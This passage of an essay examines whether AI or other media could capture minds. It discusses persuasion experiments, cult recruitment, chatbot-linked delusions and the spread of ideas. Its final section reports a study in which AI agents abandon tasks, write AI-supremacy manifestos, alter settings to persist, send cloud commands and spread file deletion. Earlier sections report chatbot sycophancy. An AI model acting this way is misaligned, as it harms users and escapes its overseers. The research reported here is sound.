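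However, collecting the signal took about 8,400 hours of people's time (56,283 conversations at nine minutes each), which is a lot for what it achieved. On commercial models the same method added only 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were so alike that the reward model had little to choose from. Simply training open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no reliable effect.

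More intensive training might have a larger effect. The reward model could only choose among drafts written under the same instructions, and the researchers regard their result as a lower bound. But a reward model is another surrogate, so a system that optimises harder against it will increasingly exploit its errors.

Companies with popular chatbots may have a signal that is easier to collect, because their users sometimes say that they have changed their minds. These remarks don't reliably predict what people will believe a month later, but there are a great many of them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that supported the 2026 study, is withholding most of the transcripts, partly because transcripts labelled with their persuasive effects could help someone train an AI to persuade people.

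The evidence is mixed on whether AI has become more persuasive since GPT-4o, and some sceptics say it hasn't. The newer GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points in 2025, and the AI systems in the 2026 study moved them by about 13 or 14. The comparison is rough because the issues and conversation lengths differed, but it doesn't suggest a sharp rise. However, Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model, was consistently the best performer in the 2026 experiments on attitudes.

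### When a slight advantage is enough

A persuader who usually fails can still do harm. Suppose 50 employees can each open a locked system, and an attacker needs only one of them to give in. If each has a 1% chance of giving in, the chance that at least one will is 39%. If each has a 2% chance, it rises to 64%. These figures are illustrative, and they assume that the employees don't warn one another.

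A slight advantage can also shift power between organisations. According to the 2026 study, a company or government could use AI to replace the professional persuaders it now hires for text campaigns. Even if every side had the same systems, the firms that supply them could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

A five-point shift in these experiments may not change an election result. The experiments measured agreement on a 100-point scale, and a voter who moves from 20 to 25 still votes the same way. Bocconi University's article says that a five-point swing across millions of voters can decide an election, which is true if the swing is in votes. Opponents can also use persuasive AI, and most of the effect disappears within months.

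Above all, people have to agree to take part. Holding 14-minute conversations with a million voters would take about 233,000 hours of the voters' time, and the participants in these studies were paid to take part. Both papers express doubt that many people would volunteer for long political discussions with an AI. An attacker who needs one employee's password has to hold the attention of far fewer people.

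## What does longer exposure add?

Fourteen minutes of typing gives a persuader little time, and the cases that look most like mind capture took weeks or longer. The most closely studied cases involve religious movements that turned strangers into full-time members, and chatbots whose users developed delusions.

### Who became a Moonie?

In the 1970s, many parents believed that the Unification Church, a movement founded by the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon, had brainwashed their children. Young people attended a weekend workshop, and some soon gave up everything else to work for the movement.

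The British sociologist Eileen Barker spent nearly seven years studying these "Moonies" and published her findings in *The Making of a Moonie* (1984). Barker (2011) recalled that she had insisted on independent funding and a complete list of British members, so that she could choose interviewees at random. The interviews usually lasted eight hours or more, and she lived in the movement's centres for days or weeks at a time. British Religion in Numbers, a catalogue of surveys, lists her samples as 224 members, 217 people at workshops and 1,621 applicants.

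Barker found that 90% of 1,000 people who attended an overnight workshop in 1979 had no further involvement. About 8% joined for more than a week, and just under 4% were still members two years later. A review of Barker's book in The Spectator (1984) gave 10% for those who joined for more than a week and the same 4% for those still members after two years.

*Psychological induction into the large-group*, a psychiatric study of the movement's 21-day workshop sequences, found a similar pattern, with 71% of guests leaving after the first two days and 9% eventually joining. A mind-capturing input has to work reliably, but these workshops failed to recruit about nine in ten guests.

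### The cost of a lasting convert

These figures don't include the hours that members spent recruiting, so estimating that time requires assumptions. The Spectator's reviewer wrote that members never left a guest alone for a moment. If that meant one member spent 14 hours a day with each guest, a two-day workshop would take 28 hours of members' time per guest. With 4% of guests becoming lasting members, the movement would need 25 guests, and 700 hours of members' time, to gain one lasting member.

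That covers only the first weekend. Suppose the remaining guests started the rest of a 21-day sequence. Of every 100 people, 29 would stay after the weekend, and 9 of those would complete the remaining 19 days. If the other 20 left halfway through on average, the later stages would take 361 guest-days, or about 5,050 hours. Adding the 2,800 hours for the first weekend gives about 7,850 hours. Divided by four lasting members, that is nearly 2,000 hours each, or about a year of full-time work.

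This estimate combines figures from two studies, and the number of guests per recruiter is a guess. If each recruiter looked after three guests at once, the estimate would fall to about 650 hours. But it leaves out the time spent finding the guests and looking after the new members for two years.

### Brainwashing or selection?

Brainwashing usually means a technique that changes someone's beliefs and loyalties without their free choice. People who think the Unification Church used brainwashing find the 4% figure alarmingly high. They point out that only about 1% of the people at Billy Graham's evangelical rallies answered his call to come forward. Those people then went home to their families and jobs, while the Moonies who stayed became full-time missionaries.

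They also have a reason to distrust the British figures, because the movement's camp at Boonville in California had a reputation for unusually systematic and effective recruiting, and some British members considered the American members fanatics. Finally, the sociologist Stephen Kent argued that brainwashing is much more useful for keeping members than for obtaining them. If he's right, counting the people who leave after a weekend misses most of the effect.

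People who give up a weekend for a religious workshop are probably more interested to begin with than the average person in a stadium, which weakens the comparison with Graham's rallies. The main sceptical reply is that the workshops selected people as they went along. In the 21-day study, the guests who stayed after the first two days already felt closer to the group and accepted more of its beliefs than those who left. Those who finally joined had weaker personal ties outside the movement than those who dropped out later. A series of workshops could therefore end with only devoted recruits even if it had changed nobody, because everyone else had left.

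The drop-out rate after joining also counts against Kent's version. At least half of the people who joined for more than a week had left within two years, so any technique for retaining them was not very powerful, although some may have left before it had much time to work.

Richardson argues in *A critique of brainwashing claims* that the idea of brainwashing is popular because it is useful to so many people. Leaders of society can blame a technique when talented young people reject their values, and rival religious leaders can use the accusation against a competitor. Everyone except the movement's own members escapes some responsibility. These motives are a good reason to be wary of what the parties say, but they don't show that the accusation is false.

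Selection and influence can also work together, since someone with few outside ties may be both more likely to stay and easier to change. Researchers would have to assign people to the workshops at random to separate the two, but these studies followed people who chose to come. The evidence rules out a technique that worked on most guests, but not a strong effect on a few per cent of them.

### What a group has that a message lacks

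A leaflet's text is the same for every reader, however they react. Members of a group can see that a guest looks doubtful and try something else, so they get the kind of feedback that shortens a search. They can also reward the guest for staying. Someone in Liverpool told Barker she had a beautiful nose, and in San Francisco she received a rose as "beautiful person of the weekend".

A workshop also keeps guests away from friends who might disagree with what they hear, and leaves them little time to think it over alone. For those who join, the group can become their home, their work and most of their friendships. Leaving then means losing all of these at once, a pressure no leaflet can create, so a member may stay even after they stop believing.

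These advantages require people and time, and even then The Spectator's reviewer thought the methods "work a bit, but not very well".

### Delusions in long conversations

Chatbots can react and give praise faster than any human recruiter. They can't keep anyone in a remote camp, but some users are already isolated, and a chatbot on a phone is available all day.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the conversations of 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. Their logs contained 391,562 messages, or more than 20,000 per person on average. About half of the logs contained pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light. One person, who had started by using a chatbot to write fiction, came to believe it was a sentient version of one of the characters, and another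 person took their own life.

The team used a language model to label the messages, and its labels matched human readers' labels 78% of the time. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages contained sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement. In 37.5% of them, the chatbot told the user that they or their ideas had grand significance. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was about seven times more likely than usual to do the same within its next few messages. Some users wrote texts to restore "their" chatbot's personality in a new conversation, and other people could copy these texts.

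Conversations continued on average more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. The romance may have kept people talking, or people who were going to talk for hours may have been more likely to become romantic. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't show which is right. The 19 people had also come forward because something went wrong, and the study has no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm.

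These cases are closer to capture than anything in the single-conversation experiments, because some people seriously damaged their careers and relationships by acting on their new beliefs. But nobody had set out to make them believe in faster-than-light travel. The chatbots mostly encouraged ideas that the users were already developing. An attacker who controlled a chatbot might be able to make it praise only the ideas that served the attacker's goals and ignore the rest, but we can't tell from these logs how well that would work.

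### Small rates and large numbers

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar problems in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025, using Claude itself to classify the conversations. In 0.076% of them, they found a severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality, for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion. In 0.048%, the user showed signs of actually having adopted a distorted belief, for example by acting on a conspiracy theory.

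As in Moore's cases, the chatbot usually endorsed a user's existing belief, and the claims generally grew more extreme as the conversation went on. Other users sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and regretted it afterwards, saying things like "it wasn't me". Under Christiano's test, this kind of regret is a sign of bad persuasion. Users gave more thumbs-up ratings than average to conversations with at least a moderate potential for harm. A company that trains its chatbot to win approval could therefore unintentionally make such conversations more common.

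OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, the first figure amounts to 560,000 people a week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

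But not all of these people are ill. OpenAI warns that even an accurate test for something rare can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If one user in every 10,000 had symptoms, and the system flagged that user and six who didn't, it would report a rate of 0.07% instead of 0.01%. Some people also develop psychosis or mania every week for reasons unrelated to chatbots, so even an accurate count of users with symptoms would include people whom ChatGPT hasn't harmed.

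| Source | What it counts | Rate | Number at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week | 0.07% | 700,000 per billion users |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 76,000 a day |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with signs that a user adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 48,000 a day |

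The daily figures assume 100 million conversations a day. One person can have many conversations, so rates per conversation can't be compared with rates per user, even though they look alike.

Whether the success rate or the total number of people affected matters more depends on the attacker's goal. A method that works on one person in a thousand is of little use for controlling a particular official, but among a million users it would work on about a thousand, which is enough for an attacker who doesn't care which people they are.

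### Did the chatbot cause it?

Hospital records contain fewer false alarms, because a clinician has examined the patient. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 people (0.013%) whose chatbot use had apparently worsened their psychosis.

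It was the first psychotic episode for 17 of the 28, but at least 14 of those 17 had taken psychiatric medication before, since 25 of the 28 had. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

Bergson and colleagues' 0.013% is the share of psychiatric patients whose notes mention a harmful effect of chatbot use at some point in more than three years. They say this figure "converges" with OpenAI's estimates, but those measure something different, the share of chatbot users with possible symptoms in one week. The 0.013% is probably too low even for the hospital's own patients, because the search could only find chatbot use recorded in their notes.

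In Denmark, researchers searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that chatbots seemed to have harmed 38 of them. Eleven of these cases involved delusions. In the same notes, the researchers found 32 patients who had used chatbots in ways that might have helped, such as for company when they were lonely.

Individual case reports show why the cause is hard to identify. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but drugs were also a cause. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. Its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. When her parents brought her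 to hospital, she had delusions of grandeur, but she also had a fever and had been unable to sleep for a week, and doctors tested her extensively for physical illness.

Long conversations can also be an early symptom of illness. Someone who is becoming manic may sleep less and write to a chatbot all night, and the log would look much the same whether or not the chatbot had caused the illness. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on chatbot safety, argues that the risk usually builds over days or weeks, with no single tipping point. This gradual build-up makes it even harder to tell whether the illness or the long conversations came first.

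Morrin also reviewed 20 media reports of such cases for *The Lancet Psychiatry*. According to the Romanian news report *Cercetătorii trag un semnal de alarmă* (Știrile ProTV), he concluded that chatbots may encourage delusions in vulnerable people, but that it's unclear whether they can cause psychosis in anyone else. In the same article, Canadian researcher Kwame McKenzie points out that many people with early signs of psychotic thinking never develop psychosis.

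If a vulnerable person would have stayed well without the chatbot, the chatbot was a cause of their illness. McKenzie's point matters because people often treat prior vulnerability as proof that the chatbot wasn't a cause. Flashing cartoons cause seizures only in people with photosensitive epilepsy, but they do cause them. Vulnerability limits how many people a chatbot can affect in this way.

### What randomised trials can detect

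Random assignment solves the problem of which came first, and researchers have used it to study a few weeks of chatbot use. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a three-week trial in which people either talked to Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or played word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial of this design with 183 participants. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games were found to be more habit-forming than the chatbot.

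A four-week trial had less reassuring results. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports that participants were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot at the end than at the start. They were slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less with other people. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the changes in loneliness and socialising might have come from something else, such as the holidays.

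The chatbot's personality seems to matter too. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) adjusted a model's internal activity to make it seek or avoid a relationship with the user, and randomly assigned people to different versions for 20 daily sessions. The effects depended on the strength of the adjustment and the amount of exposure. An attacker could presumably make a chatbot seek relationships more strongly.

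We can't learn much about delusions from any of these trials, because they are far too small. If half of the 183 people used the companion, and it made one user in 1,000 delusional, there would be only a 9% chance of seeing even one case. Detecting an increase from one case in 1,000 to two would take about 24,000 people in each group, by the sample-size rule used earlier for testing messages. The trials are good evidence that a few weeks with a companion doesn't capture most people, but they don't rule out a rare and serious effect on some.

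### When attention costs almost nothing

Members of the Unification Church had to spend time on every convert. If we assume that a recruiter's time is worth £10 an hour and that a chatbot can provide an hour of attention for a penny, the 700 to 2,000 hours for one lasting member would cost £7,000 to £20,000 with human recruiters and £7 to £20 with chatbots.

Nobody has shown that a chatbot could match the movement's 4%. A chatbot has no communal house or crowd of friendly believers to offer, but it could make up for a lower success rate by trying to recruit more people. It could also keep working on people whom a human recruiter would give up on, as long as they kept replying.

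A chatbot can talk to a million people at once, but that doesn't reduce the time needed from those people, and their time is limited. With one recruiter for each guest, the guests also spend 700 to 2,000 hours for every lasting convert, and most of those hours come from people who will eventually leave.

People give that time more readily to companionship than to political argument. Few would volunteer for weeks of debate about housing policy, but Moore's participants sent and received tens of thousands of messages without being paid. If OpenAI's estimate is right, more than a million people a week already show signs of strong attachment to ChatGPT. An attacker who controlled a popular companion would already have an audience like this, which an outsider would have to build.

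Outsiders would also have to compete with one another, because companions are getting cheaper for everyone. If someone talks to chatbots for two hours a day and splits the time equally among ten, each gets 12 minutes.

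## What must an idea do to spread from person to person?

An attacker who doesn't control a popular chatbot or a television network needs the people already affected by an idea to pass it on to others. The usual term for an idea that spreads this way is "meme," which the biologist Richard Dawkins coined in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). He used it for any piece of culture, such as a tune or a catchphrase, that people pass on by imitation, much as parents pass on genes. A gene can become common without benefiting its carriers, and Dawkins thought the same was true of memes.

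### Counting new carriers

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new carriers that each carrier of an idea produces:

R = people told per carrier × chance that each of them adopts the idea and retells it

Suppose each carrier tells 20 people, and 2% of them adopt the idea and retell it. Then R is 20 × 0.02, or 0.4. One starting carrier produces 0.4 new carriers on average, who produce 0.16 more, and so on. The total is 1 / (1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 carriers including the first. Even this much retelling is useful to someone with an audience. If an advertiser recruits a million carriers directly, word of mouth adds about 670,000 more.

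If 6% adopt and retell the idea, R is 1.2 and the number of carriers grows by a fifth each round. Starting from one person, it takes about 76 rounds for a single round to add a million people. Growth slows as carriers more often talk to people who have already adopted the idea. Once a sixth of the susceptible people have adopted it, each carrier produces only one new carrier. In a population where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, the spread ends after reaching about 31% of them. About two times in three, an idea with these odds that starts with one person dies out by chance before it spreads widely.

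An idea can therefore spread while failing with 94% of the people who hear it. Capture needs reliability, but spread only needs enough listeners.

### Most things hardly spread at all

Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, followed about a billion cases of someone introducing a link to a news story, video, picture or petition on Twitter. On average, ten introductions led to three further postings. That makes 1.3 carriers per introduction, which implies an R of about 0.23 by the formula above. In about one case in 4,000, at least 100 people posted the link. The researchers compared their simulations with the large cases, and the best-fitting simulation used an R of about 0.5.

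Some links did become very popular, but usually because someone with a huge following posted them. The researchers measured this by the average number of shares separating any two people in a cascade, which is everyone who gets an item, directly or indirectly, from one starting person. The average is about 2 if everybody copies a single source, and it rises when the link passes along long chains of people. For images and videos, the median stayed below 3 even in cascades of 10,000 or more postings. Petitions, which celebrities may have less interest in posting, scored between 7 and 8. *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* (2020) also gives low figures for the Chinese platform Weibo, where the median was about 2 for small cascades and 2.3 for those approaching 3,000 people.

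The same pattern appears outside Twitter. In *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks*, Goel, Watts and Goldstein (2012) compared seven online settings, including a game, a charity campaign and a paid telephone service. Between 94% and 99% of the people who took something up had either started by themselves or got it directly from someone who had.

These studies cover typical content, but an attacker would try to make something exceptional. In *Do Diffusion Protocols Govern Cascade Growth?*, Cheng, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) looked at 98 of the largest cascades on Facebook and reported an R of about 1.8 for all of them. But they averaged only over participants who had recruited at least one other person. In a finished cascade, everyone except the starters has exactly one recruiter, so the average over all participants is always slightly below 1. An average of 1.8 among the recruiters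 therefore means that at least 44% of participants recruited nobody. The figure also can't be used to predict how a new idea will spread, because the researchers chose cascades that had already succeeded.

These cascades grew large in very different ways. In the Ice Bucket Challenge, people filmed themselves pouring ice water over their heads to support research on a nerve disease, then nominated friends to do the same. They posted more than 17 million videos.

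| How people passed it on | Exposures per participant | Average delay before joining in |
|---|---|---|
| Resharing a post | 79 | 23 seconds |
| Adding a frame to a profile picture | 160 | 2.6 minutes |
| Asking for volunteers and giving each a task | 52 | 3.6 hours |
| Nominating particular friends | 6 | 12.3 hours |

A nomination reaches few people, but ignoring it in front of one's friends is embarrassing. An attacker can therefore make up for a small audience with social pressure. Nominations spread more slowly, however, since people took nearly 2,000 times as long to answer one as to reshare a post.

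The table also shows that a second exposure can change the chance of adoption, which the formula for R treats as fixed. People were less likely to reshare a post after seeing it twice than after seeing it once. But for nearly all the profile frames, and for all the cascades that asked for volunteers, a second exposure made people more likely to join. They seem to have waited to see whether others would join. A demanding idea might therefore fail to spread from one carrier but still spread from a group of friends who adopt it together.

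### What survives ten retellings?

An idea must also remain the same idea as it spreads. If each retelling preserves 90% of the content, about 35% (0.9^10) remains after ten retellings. That may be enough for a joke, because only the punchline has to survive.

Imperfect copying would ruin the three-word magic phrase from the section on search. Suppose each word has a 90% chance of surviving a retelling, and the phrase works only if all three do. The phrase then survives 73% of retellings (0.9^3). If R would be 1.2 with perfect copying, it falls to 0.87 counting only working copies, and the phrase dies out. For an eight-word phrase, R falls to about 0.52. An attack that depends on exact details therefore needs either very accurate copying or an R high enough to stay above 1 despite the errors.

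The anthropologist Dan Sperber objects that people mostly don't copy ideas. In *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000), he argued that we could find very similar versions of a cultural item, trace the chain of events connecting them, and still not have found the kind of inheritance that memes require. People may rebuild the item from what they already know instead of copying it. For example, someone who glances at a crookedly drawn five-pointed star and later draws it from memory will probably draw a regular star, because they remembered "a star" and already knew how to draw one.

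Rebuilding can make an idea more stable than the 35% figure suggests, because each person repairs the previous person's mistakes. But this only helps with ideas that people find natural. If an attacker had hidden something in the exact way the star was crooked, the first person to redraw the star would have removed what was hidden.

People copy some things exactly, though, often because the text includes an order to do so. The Book of Revelation includes a threat of plagues for anyone who adds to it. Under Jewish law, a Torah scroll with one letter missing is unfit for use until a scribe corrects it. Chain letters also include orders to copy them, and researchers have followed them in detail.

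Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg (2008), in *Tracing information flow on a global scale using Internet chain-letter data*, reconstructed the path of an email petition against the coming war in Iraq. Each recipient was supposed to add their name to the list and forward the letter to friends. They found 637 different copies in mailing list archives and combined their lists of names into a tree of 18,119 people. The median signatory was 288 steps from the start. If each step preserved 90% of the content, practically nothing would survive that many steps. Keeping half the content would require preserving about 99.8% at each step.

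Some people who copied the email replaced names with those of politicians, and others dropped, repeated or rearranged blocks of names. Still, the researchers had to remove only 483 of 19,784 links between names to get a consistent tree.

The petition's R was probably modest, even though its chains were long. In the tree, 94% of people had exactly one successor, but the researchers could see only branches that ended with someone posting the letter publicly, so they may have missed many that died out. Goel and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.99 for the R of such chain letters, which is just too low for lasting growth.

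In *Information Evolution in Social Networks*, Adamic, Lento and colleagues (2014) studied thousands of texts that Facebook users had copied and pasted before the site had a share button. One began "No one should die because they cannot afford health care" and asked readers to post it for the rest of the day. People copied it without changes 89% of the time. Their edits accumulated over successive copies, but many were harmless, such as changing "the rest of the day" to "the next 24 hours". Across the texts, how often people edited one was almost unrelated to how widely it spread.

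Telling readers to copy a text seemed to help it spread. Versions containing the words "please post this as" had about 2.6 times as many copies, on average, as versions of the same text without them. Versions that dared readers by predicting that most "won't" copy the text but a better minority "will" averaged 11 copies, compared with 7 for all versions. This doesn't prove that the wording caused the difference, but the same wording appeared in many unrelated texts.

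So Sperber's objection is weakest where people copy text by machine or under strict rules, but it still applies to how they interpret the text. Christians have copied the same verses for centuries while disagreeing about what the verses require. Exact copying would preserve a magic phrase, but not necessarily an argument that captures people only when they interpret it in one way.

### Tics that spread through media

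Reposting a link is voluntary. A better test for capture is whether media can spread something that people don't choose to do.

Between May and September 2021, Fremer, Szejko and colleagues (2022) examined 32 patients in Hanover who made movements and noises resembling those of Tourette syndrome. They report in *Mass social media-induced illness presenting with Tourette-like behavior* that the patients' complex movements and noises outnumbered the simple ones nine to one, unlike in ordinary tics. They attributed the outbreak to social media.

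The symptoms could last for years. Hartung, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) interviewed 30 such patients an average of 26 months later for *Long-Term Follow-Up of Patients with Mass Social Media-Induced Illness*. Seven had recovered completely, 19 had improved and four reported no change.

Social media may not be the whole explanation. In *The Rise of Functional Tic-Like Behaviors*, Martindale and Mink (2022) note that researchers have also blamed the psychological strain of the COVID-19 pandemic. Similar outbreaks happened earlier. *A systematic review to characterize functional tic-like behaviors* describes one at a high school in Le Roy, New York, in 2011 and 2012, which affected 18 adolescents and one young adult. Experts suspected that intense news coverage had made it worse.

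These outbreaks are good evidence that something people see or hear can contribute to lasting, unwanted behaviour, but weaker evidence of an R above 1. The Hanover patients could all have picked up the behaviour from popular videos without passing it to anyone, which would make that outbreak another broadcast. In Le Roy the symptoms may have passed between classmates, but the cluster was small. And since the patients' bodies could already make such movements, they may have needed a cue rather than detailed instructions.

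### Too precise to pass on

To spread through its hosts' own efforts, an idea has to be simple enough for them to reproduce. This is an argument against attacks that both capture and replicate, because if capturing someone takes great precision, the victim usually can't do it to anybody else. A picture tuned to the last brightness value might capture the first viewer, but that viewer can't redraw it. A small colour image of 150,000 numbers, at eight bits each, holds 1.2 million bits. People can produce about ten bits a second, so dictating the image would take 33 hours even with a perfect memory.

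The Unification Church's recruiting meets this condition. Staying with a guest and praising them takes patience but little precision, so a new member can learn it from a few spoken instructions. But recruiting is slow, and at the earlier estimate of 650 to 2,000 hours per lasting member, someone who did it full time for a year would gain between one and three. R could exceed 1 if members stayed long enough, but each round of growth would take months.

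However, a victim can forward the file, which contains all the precise detail, instead of redrawing the picture. Even when users had to copy and paste, they could pass on a text without being able to write it, and *The Effects of Evolutionary Adaptations on Spreading Processes in Complex Networks* (2018) points out that they can now just press "share".

I think this reply defeats the argument as a general rule, but it requires a different kind of attack.

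A forwarded file is the same for every recipient, so it can spread only if it works on many people. The most precise control described so far, over clusters of neurons in monkeys, depended on recordings from each animal's brain. A file tuned that closely to one person would probably have no effect on their friends.

An attacker could get around this by having victims forward a link to a chatbot, which can adapt to whoever opens it. The victim then needs neither precision nor skill, but each new person has to spend time with the chatbot. Suppose a victim sends the link to 200 contacts, 10% of them open it, and it captures one in 1,000 of those. Then R is 200 × 0.1 × 0.001, or 0.02. To reach 1, the chatbot would have to capture one in 20 of the people who open the link. (Software agents that forward messages automatically are a separate case.)

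Capture would help with one part of the calculation, the number of people each host sends the idea to. Goel, Watts and Goldstein studied things that people chose to adopt and pass on, and suggest that having to choose may hold back the spread. They contrast these with email viruses, which infected millions of computers without anyone's consent. A captured host might forward the link to every contact, whereas ordinary users rarely forward anything, but those contacts are not yet captured and can still ignore it.

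### Hosts who can't spread anything

A disabled host can't recruit anyone. If hosts recruit at a steady rate, R is that rate multiplied by the number of days they stay active. For example, if each host recruits one person every five days, R is 0.6 when the idea disables hosts after three days and 2 when it disables them after ten. Langford's picture kills its viewers at once, so they recruit no one and its R is zero.

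An attacker would naturally delay the effect to give the idea time to spread, but a delayed effect has to persist in the brain until it acts, and lasting changes are harder to produce than brief ones. Less drastic effects can also slow the spread. A convert who gives up their old friends has fewer people who trust them, and one who behaves strangely may put people off.

The trade-off is much weaker if the carriers and the victims are different people. A flickering video can cause a seizure in about one viewer in 4,000, and the other 3,999 can still forward it. This suits an attacker who wants to hurt a few strangers, but not one who wants to control the people who forward the video.

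An attacker who wants hosts to do more than forward a message also has to deal with people editing what they pass on. If the message says "send this to your friends and give me your savings", somebody will eventually drop the second half, and the shorter version will probably spread better. The attacker can prevent this by sending a file that people can't easily edit, or by making the command part of what people enjoy passing on. The Ice Bucket Challenge made donating part of the dare. In its most common form, people could give to charity instead of being doused with ice water.

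## Do self-replicating ideas spread among AI agents?

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a file system or a messaging service, to carry out tasks by itself. Agents increasingly work in teams and write to one another. They could be better hosts for a self-replicating idea than people, because they can copy a long text exactly in seconds. They are also much easier to study, because a researcher can start the same agent a hundred times from the same state.

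In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried to build ideas that spread between agents through ordinary, readable messages. They call an idea a mind virus if an agent that adopts it then behaves in ways that spread it to other agents, whatever other effects it has on that agent. They first tested whether it was possible to make one at all, and then how far it would spread under more realistic conditions.

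### Six programmers and a cause

In the first experiment, six agents running on the same model shared a coding project. They took tasks from a common queue, wrote files, sent one another private messages and kept notes in a memory file. The researchers told one of the six to adopt and spread an idea, and removed all its tools except messaging. Each agent had 30 turns.

Two of the ideas, concern for whale welfare and concern for AI welfare, were mostly benign. The other two, AI supremacy over humans and the global dominance of one country (China, the United States or Germany), were harmful.

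At the end, the agents received a notice that they were about to lose their context, the running text that a language model works from, and had one last turn to write down what mattered to them. Another language model then scored each agent's memory file from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as infection. For whales, an agent that only repeated what it had heard scored 1. To score 3, it had to do something of its own, such as build a tool or propose a way to help. This standard is strict, but the score still depends on what an agent writes about itself and how another model judges it.

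The researchers couldn't predict which wordings would spread, so they had to find them by trial and error. A language model proposed variations, and the team tested them on agents and kept the best, usually for about nine rounds. Knowing which model the targets run on gives an attacker a big advantage in this process, because they can practise on exact copies of the target. Someone trying to do the same to a person would have no copy that accurate to practise on.

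In one run with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, the agents set aside their exercises to discuss whale culture and write code for translating whale calls. They planned to contact whale researchers but had no email. In runs with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the AI supremacy idea, agents abandoned their tasks, wrote manifestos and changed settings so that the message would reappear later. They often discussed converting or "purging" teammates who had not joined. In the most serious escalation, which happened in one trial out of 20, agents sent commands to the cloud service they were running on.

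The benign ideas spread among agents running on nearly every model. The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

In all these runs the first carrier could write to everyone, so much of the spread was direct broadcast. The researchers also tried a layout in which the first carrier could reach only one agent, which then had to pass the idea to the other four. Far fewer agents adopted the idea, because the agent in the middle usually failed to pass it on. But they had selected these wordings for the easier layout, so a search aimed at the harder one might have found wordings that spread better.

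### Agents that forget

The second experiment tested longer chains. A carrier met one new agent, and the two could exchange messages for ten turns each. The researchers then erased the conversation from the new agent's context, leaving only the files it had saved, and introduced it to another new agent. An idea could continue down the chain only if each new agent saved it to a file and later acted on it with no memory of the conversation.

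One of the files held the agent's standing instructions. The software inserted this file into the agent's prompt at every startup, and the agent could edit it. The researchers copied this arrangement from OpenClaw, a popular program for running autonomous agents.

Many ideas kept spreading in the chain while their content changed. One began as a claim that agents owe their existence to American technology and should promote it. After several retellings, it was a remark about the type of processor and operating system they were running on. Another lost its arguments for AI rights and kept only the custom of each agent acknowledging the next. Infection rates didn't fall as the original message faded. An attacker's idea could therefore keep spreading after it has lost the belief the attacker wanted to spread.

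The search got around this by having each host copy the text word for word. Some ideologies then stayed mostly intact over ten meetings, although many that had looked promising in short tests still broke down in longer ones. Exact copying also helped keep chain letters and Facebook posts intact.

The team also built ideas that told agents to do something specific:

- leave an advertisement for a cryptocurrency in a text file
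- secretly tag a programmer's files
- delete a user's files
- install software from an unknown source.

All four ideas spread on both Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. This qualifies the finding that harmful ideas spread less easily. Haiku rejected every openly harmful ideology in the chain, but it would delete someone's files if the message made this sound helpful. Several attempts to evolve an idea that would make Haiku leak secrets all failed.

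Copying was imperfect, and some of the errors helped the ideas spread. In a test of 20 successive meetings, all four actions survived to the end. For two of them, some altered versions then infected new agents more often than the originals did. But between meetings the researchers deleted every file except the standing instructions, which made this test even more artificial than the others.

### From 55% to 1.8 contacts

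If a carrier meets k new agents and infects each with probability p, it creates an average of R = k × p new carriers, so the number of carriers grows only if k is greater than 1/p.

In the experiments with actions, the infection probability p depended heavily on where the carrier had stored the idea. Infection succeeded in 55% of attempts when the idea was in the carrier's standing instructions, so a carrier needs more than 1/0.55, or about 1.8, contacts for the idea to keep spreading. Infection succeeded in 17% of attempts when the idea was in any other file, which raises the threshold to about 5.9 contacts.

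| Where the carrier kept the idea | Share of infected agents | New agent infected | Carrier failed to pass it on | New agent didn't adopt it | Contacts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions, placed there by the researchers | – | 61% | 1% | 38% | 1.6 |
| Standing instructions, after catching it from another agent | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% | 1.8 |
| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% | 5.9 |

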